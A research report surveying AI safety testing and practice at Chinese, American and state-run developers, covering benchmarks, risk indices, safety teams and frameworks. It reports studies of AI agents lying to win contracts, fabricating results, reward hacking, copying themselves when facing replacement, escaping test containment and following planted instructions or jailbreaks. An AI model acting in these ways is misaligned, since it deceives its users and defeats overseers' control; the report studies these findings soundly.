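CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs the nearest Chinese equivalent to a national testing programme, the AI Safety Benchmark. *Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT published the first results in April 2024. The early benchmark went well beyond content security, with categories called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" that come fairly close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control.

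Later results were narrower. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time. This is useful for a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it does not measure risks from weapons or runaway agents. CAICT may have continued the other tests without reporting them, so, as with developers, a lack of published results does not show that no testing took place.

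CAICT's test of coding models was more relevant to severe harm. It found that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank published the full results in a 58-page report in November 2025. CAICT is a state body, and its publication of such a poor result shows that it does more than promote Chinese industry.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. It also notes that CAICT had anonymised most of its earlier results. Participation has sometimes been narrow, as in July 2025, when a round covered 15 models from only three companies.

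Anonymity probably persuades companies to take part, and officials can still use the average result to see where the industry is weak. But customers cannot avoid the worst model if they do not know which it is, and its developer faces no embarrassment. Certificates would solve part of this problem by naming the companies that pass. However, registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay away, and the public will not know why it did not register.

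Outside testing in the West is also voluntary, since OpenAI chooses to let METR or a government institute test its models. The main difference is that readers know which model the outsiders tested and can often read what they found. If CAICT named the models in its published results, covered weapons and loss of control, and tested models before their developers released the weights, it could serve much of the same purpose, with the advantage of giving every developer's models the same tests.

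### Who does the work

Evidence about safety staff is even patchier than evidence about tests. Companies rarely say how many people work on safety, and they count differently when they do. One may include lawyers and content moderators, while another may count only researchers who study whether models deceive their users.

Chinese companies have generally assigned safety work to their compliance departments, whose staff have little reason to look for dangers that no rule yet covers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) found that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a compliance duty, and that their shortage of computing power leaves less for testing.

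ByteDance has recently moved away from this model. In August 2026 it reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside its app Douyin and its research unit Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). The name suggests that safety is only part of the department's work, and reports do not give the number of staff working on dangerous capabilities or on data.

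In October, ByteDance set up a second unit, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, which is more clearly about frontier risks. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) traces the news to an internal email reported by The Paper, a state-backed newspaper. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites The Paper as saying that no other Chinese frontier laboratory has such a department.

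According to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, Yan Lin heads ByteDance's AI safety unit and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff will move into the unit. Their work includes making agents safer and guarding against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will write rules for how models should behave, build tests and protective systems, and monitor risks.

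AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the initial hiring drive is for only ten researchers. Transferred staff make the unit larger, and the new posts are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* says that Seed has promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and will seek independent validation from universities and other institutions. If ByteDance keeps both promises, the unit will have far more resources than a compliance office.

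Seed's reasons for working on safety are partly commercial. UDN reports that Seed sees safety as a core capability that will decide whether people can use models on a large scale. Companies will not give an agent access to their accounts if it might delete them, so ByteDance has a good business reason to make agents obedient. It has less to gain commercially from preventing a stranger from using a model to make a virus, so Seed's work on weapons will be the better sign of how careful the company is.

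The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a reason to wait before giving ByteDance much credit. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later.

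## How the models behave in independent tests

Anyone with access to a model can learn something about how careful its developer is, even if the developer publishes nothing. They can send the model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses, or give it a task that is easier to complete by cheating. But a good result isn't always due to the developer's care, since a model that gives no help with a pathogen may have been trained to refuse or may know too little to be useful.

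### Scoring fifteen developers

Concordia AI separates those two explanations in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, whose first report covered the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each domain, then combines them into a risk index. The capability score measures how well the model does things an attacker would find useful, such as exploiting software flaws or finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol. The safety score measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks. In the loss-of-control domain, honesty also counts toward the safety score, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

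A simple formula for such an index, with both scores between 0 and 100, is:

risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

Suppose a strong, well-guarded model scores 90 for capability and 75 for safety. Its risk is 90 × 0.25, or 22.5. A weak, poorly guarded model scores 30 for capability and 40 for safety, so its risk is 30 × 0.6, or 18. The weak model has much worse safeguards but a lower risk, because it could not do much damage even if it complied with every request.

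If the weak model's developer catches up and its next model scores 90 for capability but still 40 for safety, the risk triples to 54, although the developer is as careful as before. Safety scores are therefore a better guide than risk indices to what would happen if the followers led, because an index that is low only because the models are weak would rise as they became more capable.

The simple formula also takes the safety score at face value. If only a fraction *b* of the measured protection holds up in real use, the formula becomes:

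risk = capability × (1 − *b* × safety ÷ 100)

For a closed model whose developer watches for abuse, *b* might be 0.9, which would raise the strong model's risk from 22.5 to about 29. If the strong model had open weights and a user had trained away its refusals, *b* would be 0 and the risk would be the full 90. The same safety score can thus go with different levels of risk in an open and a closed model.

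### The first results

In the 2025 report, the risk indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were consistently low in all four domains. These models were also among the most capable, so limited capability cannot explain their low scores. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, then declined. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

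The declines at the three Chinese developers are encouraging, because new models are usually more capable than the ones they replace. Under the simple formula, if a developer's capability score rises from 50 to 70 while its risk falls from 30 to 21, its safety score must rise from 40 to 70. DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax probably improved their safeguards faster than their models gained dangerous skills, at least for a time.

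Across the industry, the trend was worse. Over a year, the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31 per cent in cyberattacks, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. These figures describe only the riskiest models, so one reckless developer could raise them even if every other developer improved. Grok may have contributed much of the rise in loss of control.

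Much of the increase in risk came from greater capability. The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. Reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. In the simple formula, a model with a safety score of 60 goes from a risk of 20 to 30 if its capability rises from 50 to 75 and its safeguards stay the same.

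Few developers had strong safeguards, as the results on individual tests show.

| Test | What it measures | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusal of harmful chemistry requests | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
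| StrongREJECT | Resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests give quite different impressions of the same industry. A model could refuse most harmful biology requests on one test and answer most of them on the other. A refusal rate published without the name of the test is therefore unreliable, whether it comes from a company or a critic.

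Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks. Google's models did not, although Google is one of the three Western companies with the highest grades from the Future of Life Institute.

Concordia AI also compared open-weight with closed models and found that the most capable were mostly closed. Otherwise, the two groups had similar capability and safety scores, except in biology, where the open-weight models scored notably lower. So developers of open-weight models generally do train them to refuse harmful requests. Open weights add danger because users can modify their copies after release.

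### Misuse and loss of control diverge

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in its first-quarter tests, but that safety against loss of control had not.

This is roughly what one would expect from how developers work. A company can collect thousands of harmful requests, train its model to refuse them and measure its progress. Customers and regulators ask for this too. Reward hacking is harder to fix, because a model may score higher by falsely reporting success than by admitting failure.

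The split is a particular problem for developers of open-weight models. Misuse safeguards are improving, but a determined user can remove them from a downloaded copy. A tendency to deceive or to ignore limits is present in every copy, even for users who want the model to behave well.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. By August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed what it called a key threshold. Expressing the increase as a ratio can exaggerate the change. In the simple formula, a model with a capability score of 80 goes from a risk of 8 to 24 when its safety score falls from 90 to 70, so its risk triples although it remains fairly well guarded. The new version may also use harder tests, in which case some of the increase would come from better measurement. Because several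 models crossed the threshold, one reckless developer cannot account for the whole result.

Concordia AI has also begun to do commissioned testing for a Chinese developer, DeepSeek. In November 2026 it published the resulting *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

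Those terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a tester. But Concordia AI sells advice to companies, and the hope of more commissions could still influence it. It is somewhat reassuring that the Beijing organisation reported consistently low risk for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to please Chinese developers.

DeepSeek released V3.2 a year earlier with a report that did not mention safety tests. It has now paid an outsider to look for severe risks and accepted that the findings would be public. However, if the "0813" in the model's name is its release date, the assessment came about 15 weeks after the release, too late to influence the decision to publish the weights. It could still influence the next such decision.

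### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

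One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or web pages it reads. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those based on American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.

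A ratio of 12 to 1 does not show how often either group failed. An agent cannot fail more than 100 per cent of the time, so the American rate was at most about 8 per cent. If it was 5 per cent, DeepSeek's was 60 per cent, and a company would be foolish to give such an agent access to its email. If it was 0.5 per cent, DeepSeek's was 6 per cent, which is still bad but far less alarming.

The results of the jailbreak tests are easier to interpret. BABL AI reports that, when testers used a jailbreak, DeepSeek's "most secure" model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These rates don't show how often the models comply when someone simply asks, but a person who wants to do harm can be expected to try a jailbreak.

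Hijacking mainly endangers the customer who uses the agent, so a developer that wants business customers has a commercial reason to fix it. A jailbroken model endangers third parties, who are not customers and so cannot put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor.

DeepSeek's open weights do not fully explain the gap if the 8 per cent is a plain average of the four American models. Three of those models are closed, but gpt-oss also has open weights. Even if the other three refused everything, gpt-oss cannot have complied with more than 32 per cent of the requests, about a third of DeepSeek's rate. On that assumption, a developer can publish a model's weights and still make it much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's was, at least until somebody modifies it.

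CAISI was not neutral, as it carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI. The document calls Chinese models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The Commerce Secretary called relying on DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). CAISI also reported a reason to buy American that has nothing to do with safety, which is that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

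A government body with this kind of interest could bias an evaluation without falsifying any results, either by choosing tests on which its own country's companies do well or by comparing a foreign company with the best domestic ones. CAISI seems to have done the second, intentionally or not. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that stood out in Concordia AI's tests. The American average might have been worse if CAISI had included Grok.

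There are still good reasons to believe the central finding. DeepSeek reported a similar weakness in its own technical papers, and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, also found that the GPT and Claude families resisted jailbreaks best. Anyone can also download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests. However, DeepSeek has since replaced all three models, so the rates do not describe its latest one.

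### Companies or countries

CAISI's main comparison is between Chinese and American models, but its data come from one Chinese company and two American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic. Any differences could therefore be due to the developers' nationality or to something unusual about those two American companies.

Concordia AI's wider sample supports the second explanation for jailbreaks. If being Western made the difference, Google's and xAI's models would also have scored consistently above 80, but they did not. Grok's loss-of-control risk rose sharply while GPT's and Claude's stayed low, though all three are American. Among the Chinese companies, biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's models but fell for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

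*AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, likewise reports "significant safety variation across frontier models". On its index of risky behaviour and capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk of the models then available. A company's ranking can also differ from one danger to another. xAI's Grok has a poor record on loss of control, but it refused far more of the virology questions in the Future of Life Institute's evidence than Google's model did.

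Nationality may still make a difference, since the two model families with the best jailbreak resistance are both American and no Chinese family matched them. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost their lead to DeepSeek or Alibaba, the leading models would probably be easier to misuse, at least at first. But the same would probably be true if they lost it to Google or xAI.

The countries do differ clearly on political content. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Baidu's Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media about subjects such as Taiwan's democracy and territorial disputes in the South China Sea. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, these models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time in English and almost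 67 per cent of the time in Mandarin. NewsGuard tried two of the ten claims on ten Western models, and nearly all of them corrected the falsehoods, though Meta's Llama failed once.

The comparison would be stronger if NewsGuard had tested the Western models on all ten claims. It also counted evasions as failures, so a model that declined to discuss Taiwan's president scored the same as one that made a false claim about him. Still, CAISI found a difference in the same direction, with DeepSeek's models repeating Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models.

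This result is a poor measure of how careful the companies are about weapons or runaway systems, because China's chatbot filing easily explains it. The result does show that a government can make competing companies' models behave alike on a subject it cares about.

### Deception by agents

Agents can misbehave without being told to, for instance by lying about their work or ignoring limits on what they may do. In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get round restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. The reporters were looking for such cases, and researchers had designed many of the experiments to provoke them, so the number is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave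 in ordinary use. Outside researchers, rather than Chinese companies, had built some of the agents.

In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from three universities in China and the 360 AI Security Lab had agents compete for simulated customer contracts. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer required before it bid. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 per cent. American models in the same test produced similar results.

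These rates are high partly because a session counts as a failure if it contains a single false claim. An agent that makes ten claims, each with a one-in-five chance of being false, would fail 89 per cent of the time, though a customer would still not want to buy from such an agent. The scenario is realistic, since Chinese government guidance from May 2026 names bidding and tendering as possible uses for agents.

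The researchers then let the agents learn from earlier rounds before bidding again, and deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. These increases cannot all be additions to the session rates, because adding 20 points to 84 or 88 per cent would exceed 100. They may refer to another measure, or the session rates may already include the effect of learning. The increase is worrying either way, because the agents seem to have learned that lying wins contracts, and a company that rewarded its agents only for sales could accidentally teach them the same thing.

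A second study gave 11 agents, based on Chinese and American models, tasks they could not complete properly because tools were broken or files were missing. Agents based on models from both countries guessed at answers, substituted other sources for the ones requested, invented results and fabricated files instead of reporting failure. Chatbots often state falsehoods because they lack reliable information, but these agents had information showing that the task had gone wrong. The researchers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Reuters that this distinguished the behaviour from ordinary hallucination.

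The two studies agree with Concordia AI's results on honesty, where only four models scored above 80. On this kind of behaviour, there is little sign so far that Western developers have solved a problem that Chinese developers have neglected. A ten-point difference between two models could still matter to a customer, but these studies found nothing like the gap between 94 and 8 per cent in CAISI's jailbreak tests.

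Evidence about agents that resist control is more scattered. In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University reported that a system based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had, without being told to, copied itself to another computing environment after finding information that it was about to be replaced. The experiments also covered American and French models, and none of the systems escaped onto the wider internet.

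DeepSeek said in September 2026 that agents in its training system had looked for answers through unintended channels and tried to get round safeguards, after which it tightened access controls. As with Alibaba's ROME agent, the public knows about the problem because the developer disclosed it.

NDTV's *Explained* reports that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model made by Moonshot, got past the limits meant to contain it in a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute in August 2026. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) attributes a similar finding about Kimi K3 to Frontier Security, an American organisation, and may be describing the same event.

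Reuters found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. The publicly known incidents involving American agents are more serious. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. But Singer, an expert who spoke to Reuters, noted that incidents in China might not become public.

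Chinese agents may also have caused less trouble because they are less capable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that Chinese agents showed the same warning signs as American ones, but "in less capable systems". He did not think the Chinese examples were particularly dangerous yet, but he expected misbehaviour to become more competent, and so harder to deal with, as agents improved. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that now worry American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", The Korea Times reported.

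A foreign diplomat told Reuters that officials at China's internet regulator estimated that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind the leading American models. If that lag is what keeps the misbehaviour of Chinese agents fairly harmless, it offers only a few months' protection, and none once Chinese developers take the lead.

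## Safety practice at state-run developers

Moonshot's best model may be only a few months behind the leading American ones. Most state-run developers are much further behind, so they are the least likely of the possible successors to take the lead soon. They still matter because, after a crash, a government could hire a failed company's staff and buy its chips, or decide that it needed its own frontier model.

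### Owners and models

| Developer | Owner or main backer | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research institute with Chinese government backing | Intern series |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Non-profit institute backed by the city of Beijing and the science ministry | Wu Dao and Emu series |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | The government of Abu Dhabi | Falcon series |
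| G42 | Abu Dhabi company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates; investors include the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft | Jais series |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | ALLaM series |
| Apertus project | Two Swiss federal universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus |

G42 fits the "state-run" label least well because it also has American shareholders, but its chairman runs national security policy, so it is hardly independent of the state.

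None of the six seems to be at the frontier. Shanghai AI Laboratory has twice set out to test the leading models of the day and included none of its own either time. Some of its work starts from a private company's model. For example, it built Intern-S1 (July 2025) on Alibaba's Qwen3.

### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published far more about catastrophic risk than the other five. It wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, and the two have since produced version 2.0. (TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which also has a version 2.0, is a different document.)

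AI45Lab's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists accidents and systemic risks alongside misuse and loss of control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in settings such as critical infrastructure, and systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt. In the summary, loss of control also includes a gradual weakening of oversight that no model intends.

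A red line is an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. To decide where the lines go, the developer considers three things together. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document by Concordia AI and Z.ai, define them as follows:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the rules that apply and the means of oversight.
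- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a terrorist, a careless operator or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible, especially where that ability is the missing piece.

The enabling capability might be a model's ability to find the mistake in a failed protocol for growing a dangerous virus. The threat source might be a small group with some laboratory training but no experienced virologist, and the environment might be a chatbot that anyone can use anonymously. Together they create a plausible route to an outbreak. If the same model ran only inside a hospital, for staff whose identity the operator had checked, it would have the same capability, but the group would have no easy way to use it.

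The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may deploy a green-zone model routinely with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. A state-backed Chinese laboratory helped write this stopping rule, and the Chinese AI Safety Commitments have no rule of this kind.

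Tse and colleagues point out that version 2.0's measures for the yellow zone, which covers moderately dangerous models, rely on checking users' identities, restricting what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where it runs. A developer can do none of this once it has released the weights, and Shanghai AI Laboratory releases the weights of many of its models. These measures therefore suit OpenAI's way of working better than the laboratory's.

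Tse and colleagues try to fix this in the companion document. They want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining, rather than by how it behaves on release day. They also set the danger threshold lower than for a closed model, and replace full release in the yellow zone with staged or restricted access. They add a fourth consideration, society's resilience, so a model might be acceptable only if DNA suppliers screen their orders. They don't list loss of control among the risks that open weights make worse, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

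Z.ai's participation is notable because the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework at the company a few months earlier. But the document reads more like general advice to open-weight developers than a set of promises by Z.ai.

### What the laboratory found

Shanghai AI Lab applied the first version of its framework to 18 models from seven developers (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven domains and reports no model in the red zone.

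| Domain | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

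The biological and chemical result is the least satisfying. The laboratory tested whether models could correct faulty protocols, what they knew about hazardous substances and how often they refused to share that knowledge. It could not determine from these tests how much a model would help a real attacker, and said a firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling. OpenAI took a similar position on GPT-5 and responded by adding safeguards to the model, but the laboratory had no power to do this because it was testing other developers' models.

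The laboratory put most of the 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion, which under its own rules calls for controlled deployment. That was no longer possible for the 13 models with open weights, because copies were already on thousands of computers.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated this assessment in February 2026. Version 1.5 covers 13 newer models from ten developers, six of them Chinese, but again includes none of the laboratory's own models. The update extended the work in five domains but left the assessment of biological and chemical risks unchanged, although the first assessment's findings had been least reassuring there.

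The cyberattack tests included 17 new, harder scenarios, and the models had only limited success. The deception results were more worrying. When flawed examples made up just 1 to 5 per cent of a model's additional training data, the model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects. Agents that built up their own memories and tools also drifted towards unsafe habits, such as reusing a tool that had once brought a high reward. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

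Liu and colleagues tested agents for self-replication in a setting where the copies keeping them running were at risk of termination. Under a severe threat, the rate at which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet restored its operation rose from 0 to 70 per cent. Most models managed the early steps, but few completed an effective escape, and some kept creating unnecessary copies. A good maintenance program also restores a failing service, so the result does not show that a model has a drive to survive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also a year old by then, and newer models may do better or worse.

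The researchers also tested remedies. Setting an attacking AI against a defending one improved the repair of software flaws by more than 30 per cent. A training method made one small Qwen model 62 per cent less prone to changing its opinion under persuasion. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of the models than they did, and that in some areas they had to rely on benchmark scores because there were no thorough studies of how much AI helps real people do harm.

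### Testing other people's models

AI Frontiers praised the laboratory's first assessment for building on the world's best practices. The laboratory deserves this praise as an evaluator because it tested both Chinese and American models, covered self-replication and scheming as well as misuse, and named the models, which CAICT has mostly not done.

However, an evaluator loses nothing by putting a rival's model in the yellow zone, whereas a developer that puts its own model there has to delay a release, spend money on safeguards or keep the weights private. The assessments contain no result for an Intern model, so they provide no evidence of how Shanghai AI Laboratory would behave in the developer's position. The laboratory may run the same tests on its own models before releasing them. It has the staff and software to do so, and it would be surprising if it never had. But the assessments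 earn it little credit for restraint, just as they would a private company that had graded 31 of its competitors' models and none of its own.

Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass the closed frontier and only light ones, such as a simplified evaluation, for models well below it. If the Intern models are well below the frontier, thorough testing would be a poor use of the laboratory's time, and it has a reasonable excuse for not doing it until they catch up.

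The Beijing Academy does safety research as well, but no comparable framework or assessment of its own models seems to be public.

### The Gulf developers

TII and G42 both signed the Seoul Commitments, which committed them to publishing safety frameworks by February 2025. In March 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks, including G42's but not TII's. A later edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the same twelve companies. TII may have published a framework since, but it evidently missed the deadline.

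G42 has therefore done what Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the same text, had still not done when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026. This is a modest achievement, given how poorly SaferAI's scorers rated such frameworks. A system card showing how a particular G42 model scored against the company's thresholds, and what G42 did as a result, would be more useful evidence. Neither G42 nor TII, which makes the Falcon models, seems to have published one with results on weapons or loss of control. Without such system cards, outsiders can't tell whether G42's engineers follow its framework.

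The gap is less alarming at TII than it would be at a frontier developer, because recent Falcon models are small. But TII knew what kind of models it made when it signed. If it thought they were too weak to need a framework, it could have published a short statement saying so and specifying which test results would change its mind.

Humain did not exist at the time of the Seoul summit and has made no widely known promise equivalent to those made there. There is too little public evidence to judge its safety practice.

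### Apertus

The Swiss institutions that released Apertus in September 2025 made no pledge at Seoul either, and they have no framework of the kind METR lists. Instead they published the model's weights, training data and training code, along with a long technical report, so outsiders can see how they made it in a way they can't with GPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

This kind of openness has some value for safety. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable protections for an open-weight model, because users cannot easily reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. The public has to take most developers' word for what they filtered, but a biologist can search Apertus's training data. However, its Swiss developers mainly filtered out personal information, toxic text and pages whose owners had opted out, so a good deal of virology could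 have remained in the data.

The published safety results are mostly about bias, toxic output and harmful requests, which is closer to a conventional chatbot evaluation than to Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. European law probably requires no more. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

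6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the Swiss trained a model of the same size on about 24 trillion tokens, the presumption would apply, along with the duty to test for weapons and loss-of-control risks.

### Does state ownership make a developer more careful?

A public institute does not have to beat its rivals to market, which is one reason to expect more care from it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has spent a great deal of staff time on assessments that no customer pays for, some of which put Chinese companies in a bad light. The Swiss universities were also free to release training data that a company would have kept to itself. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, which are under enormous commercial pressure, publish more about the dangers of their own models than any of the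 six state-run developers. Freedom from that pressure makes safety work easier but does not give developers a reason to do it. State ownership does not guarantee this freedom, since G42 and Humain are businesses that have to find customers.

Direct accountability is the other reason. A government that owns a developer can order it to stop. This is an advantage, but it makes the developer only as careful as its owner. Accountability also differs greatly between countries. The Swiss universities answer to an elected parliament and a free press, while TII answers to Abu Dhabi's rulers. No government is known to have used its ownership to halt a dangerous model at any of the six developers, and probably none of them has yet had a model that needed halting.

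The opposing argument starts from the fact that the state regulates AI developers as well as owning some of them. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's new group on AI safety standards. He therefore helps set the rules for all developers, including his own laboratory. His four deputies come from CAICT, a police research institute and two other state bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also found that leading research laboratories contributed to version 2.0 of TC260's governance framework.

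This could lead to weak rules, but there is little sign of that so far. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also co-wrote both of his laboratory's risk assessments, so he knows more about testing for deception than most regulators do. The conflict of interest would matter once the group proposed a limit that an Intern model failed. The overlap is harder to defend in Abu Dhabi, where an official who believed a G42 model was dangerous would have to tell a company chaired by the national security adviser. European law offers a partial remedy for models on the European market, since the European Union owns none of the six developers.

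These six cases make it difficult to test whether state-run developers are secretive, since the public knows about them largely because they publish. They are not especially secretive, and Apertus is among the most open models anywhere. But a government training a model for its army or intelligence services would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and a Swiss university's good practice would not indicate how carefully the army handled that model. The United States put the Beijing Academy on its export blacklist in March 2025, citing China's military modernisation. Even if the charge is correct, it concerns the purpose of the academy's work rather than its safety, and military laboratories can be very careful about accidents.

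Prestige is easier to see as a motive, since a government that wants a national model gets headlines from the launch and few from a safety report. That fits well with what TII did, which was to sign a pledge at an international summit and then miss the deadline. But Z.ai and Mistral, which no government owns, also signed the pledge and missed the deadline.

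## What developers do with a dangerous model

No state-run developer seems to have held back a dangerous model, probably because none has had one. Several private developers had to decide in 2026 whether to hold one back. Their decisions are better evidence of care than a pledge, because a company that holds a model back loses customers and gives its rivals time to catch up, and it would have little reason to accept those losses if it did not care about the danger.

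Some delays are weaker evidence than others, though. A company may delay a release because it is short of chips or worried about lawsuits, or because a government ordered it to wait. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities. A delay is the strongest evidence if the company chose it, lost something by it and ended it because the danger had fallen, rather than because a planned date had arrived.

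### Western restrictions and pauses

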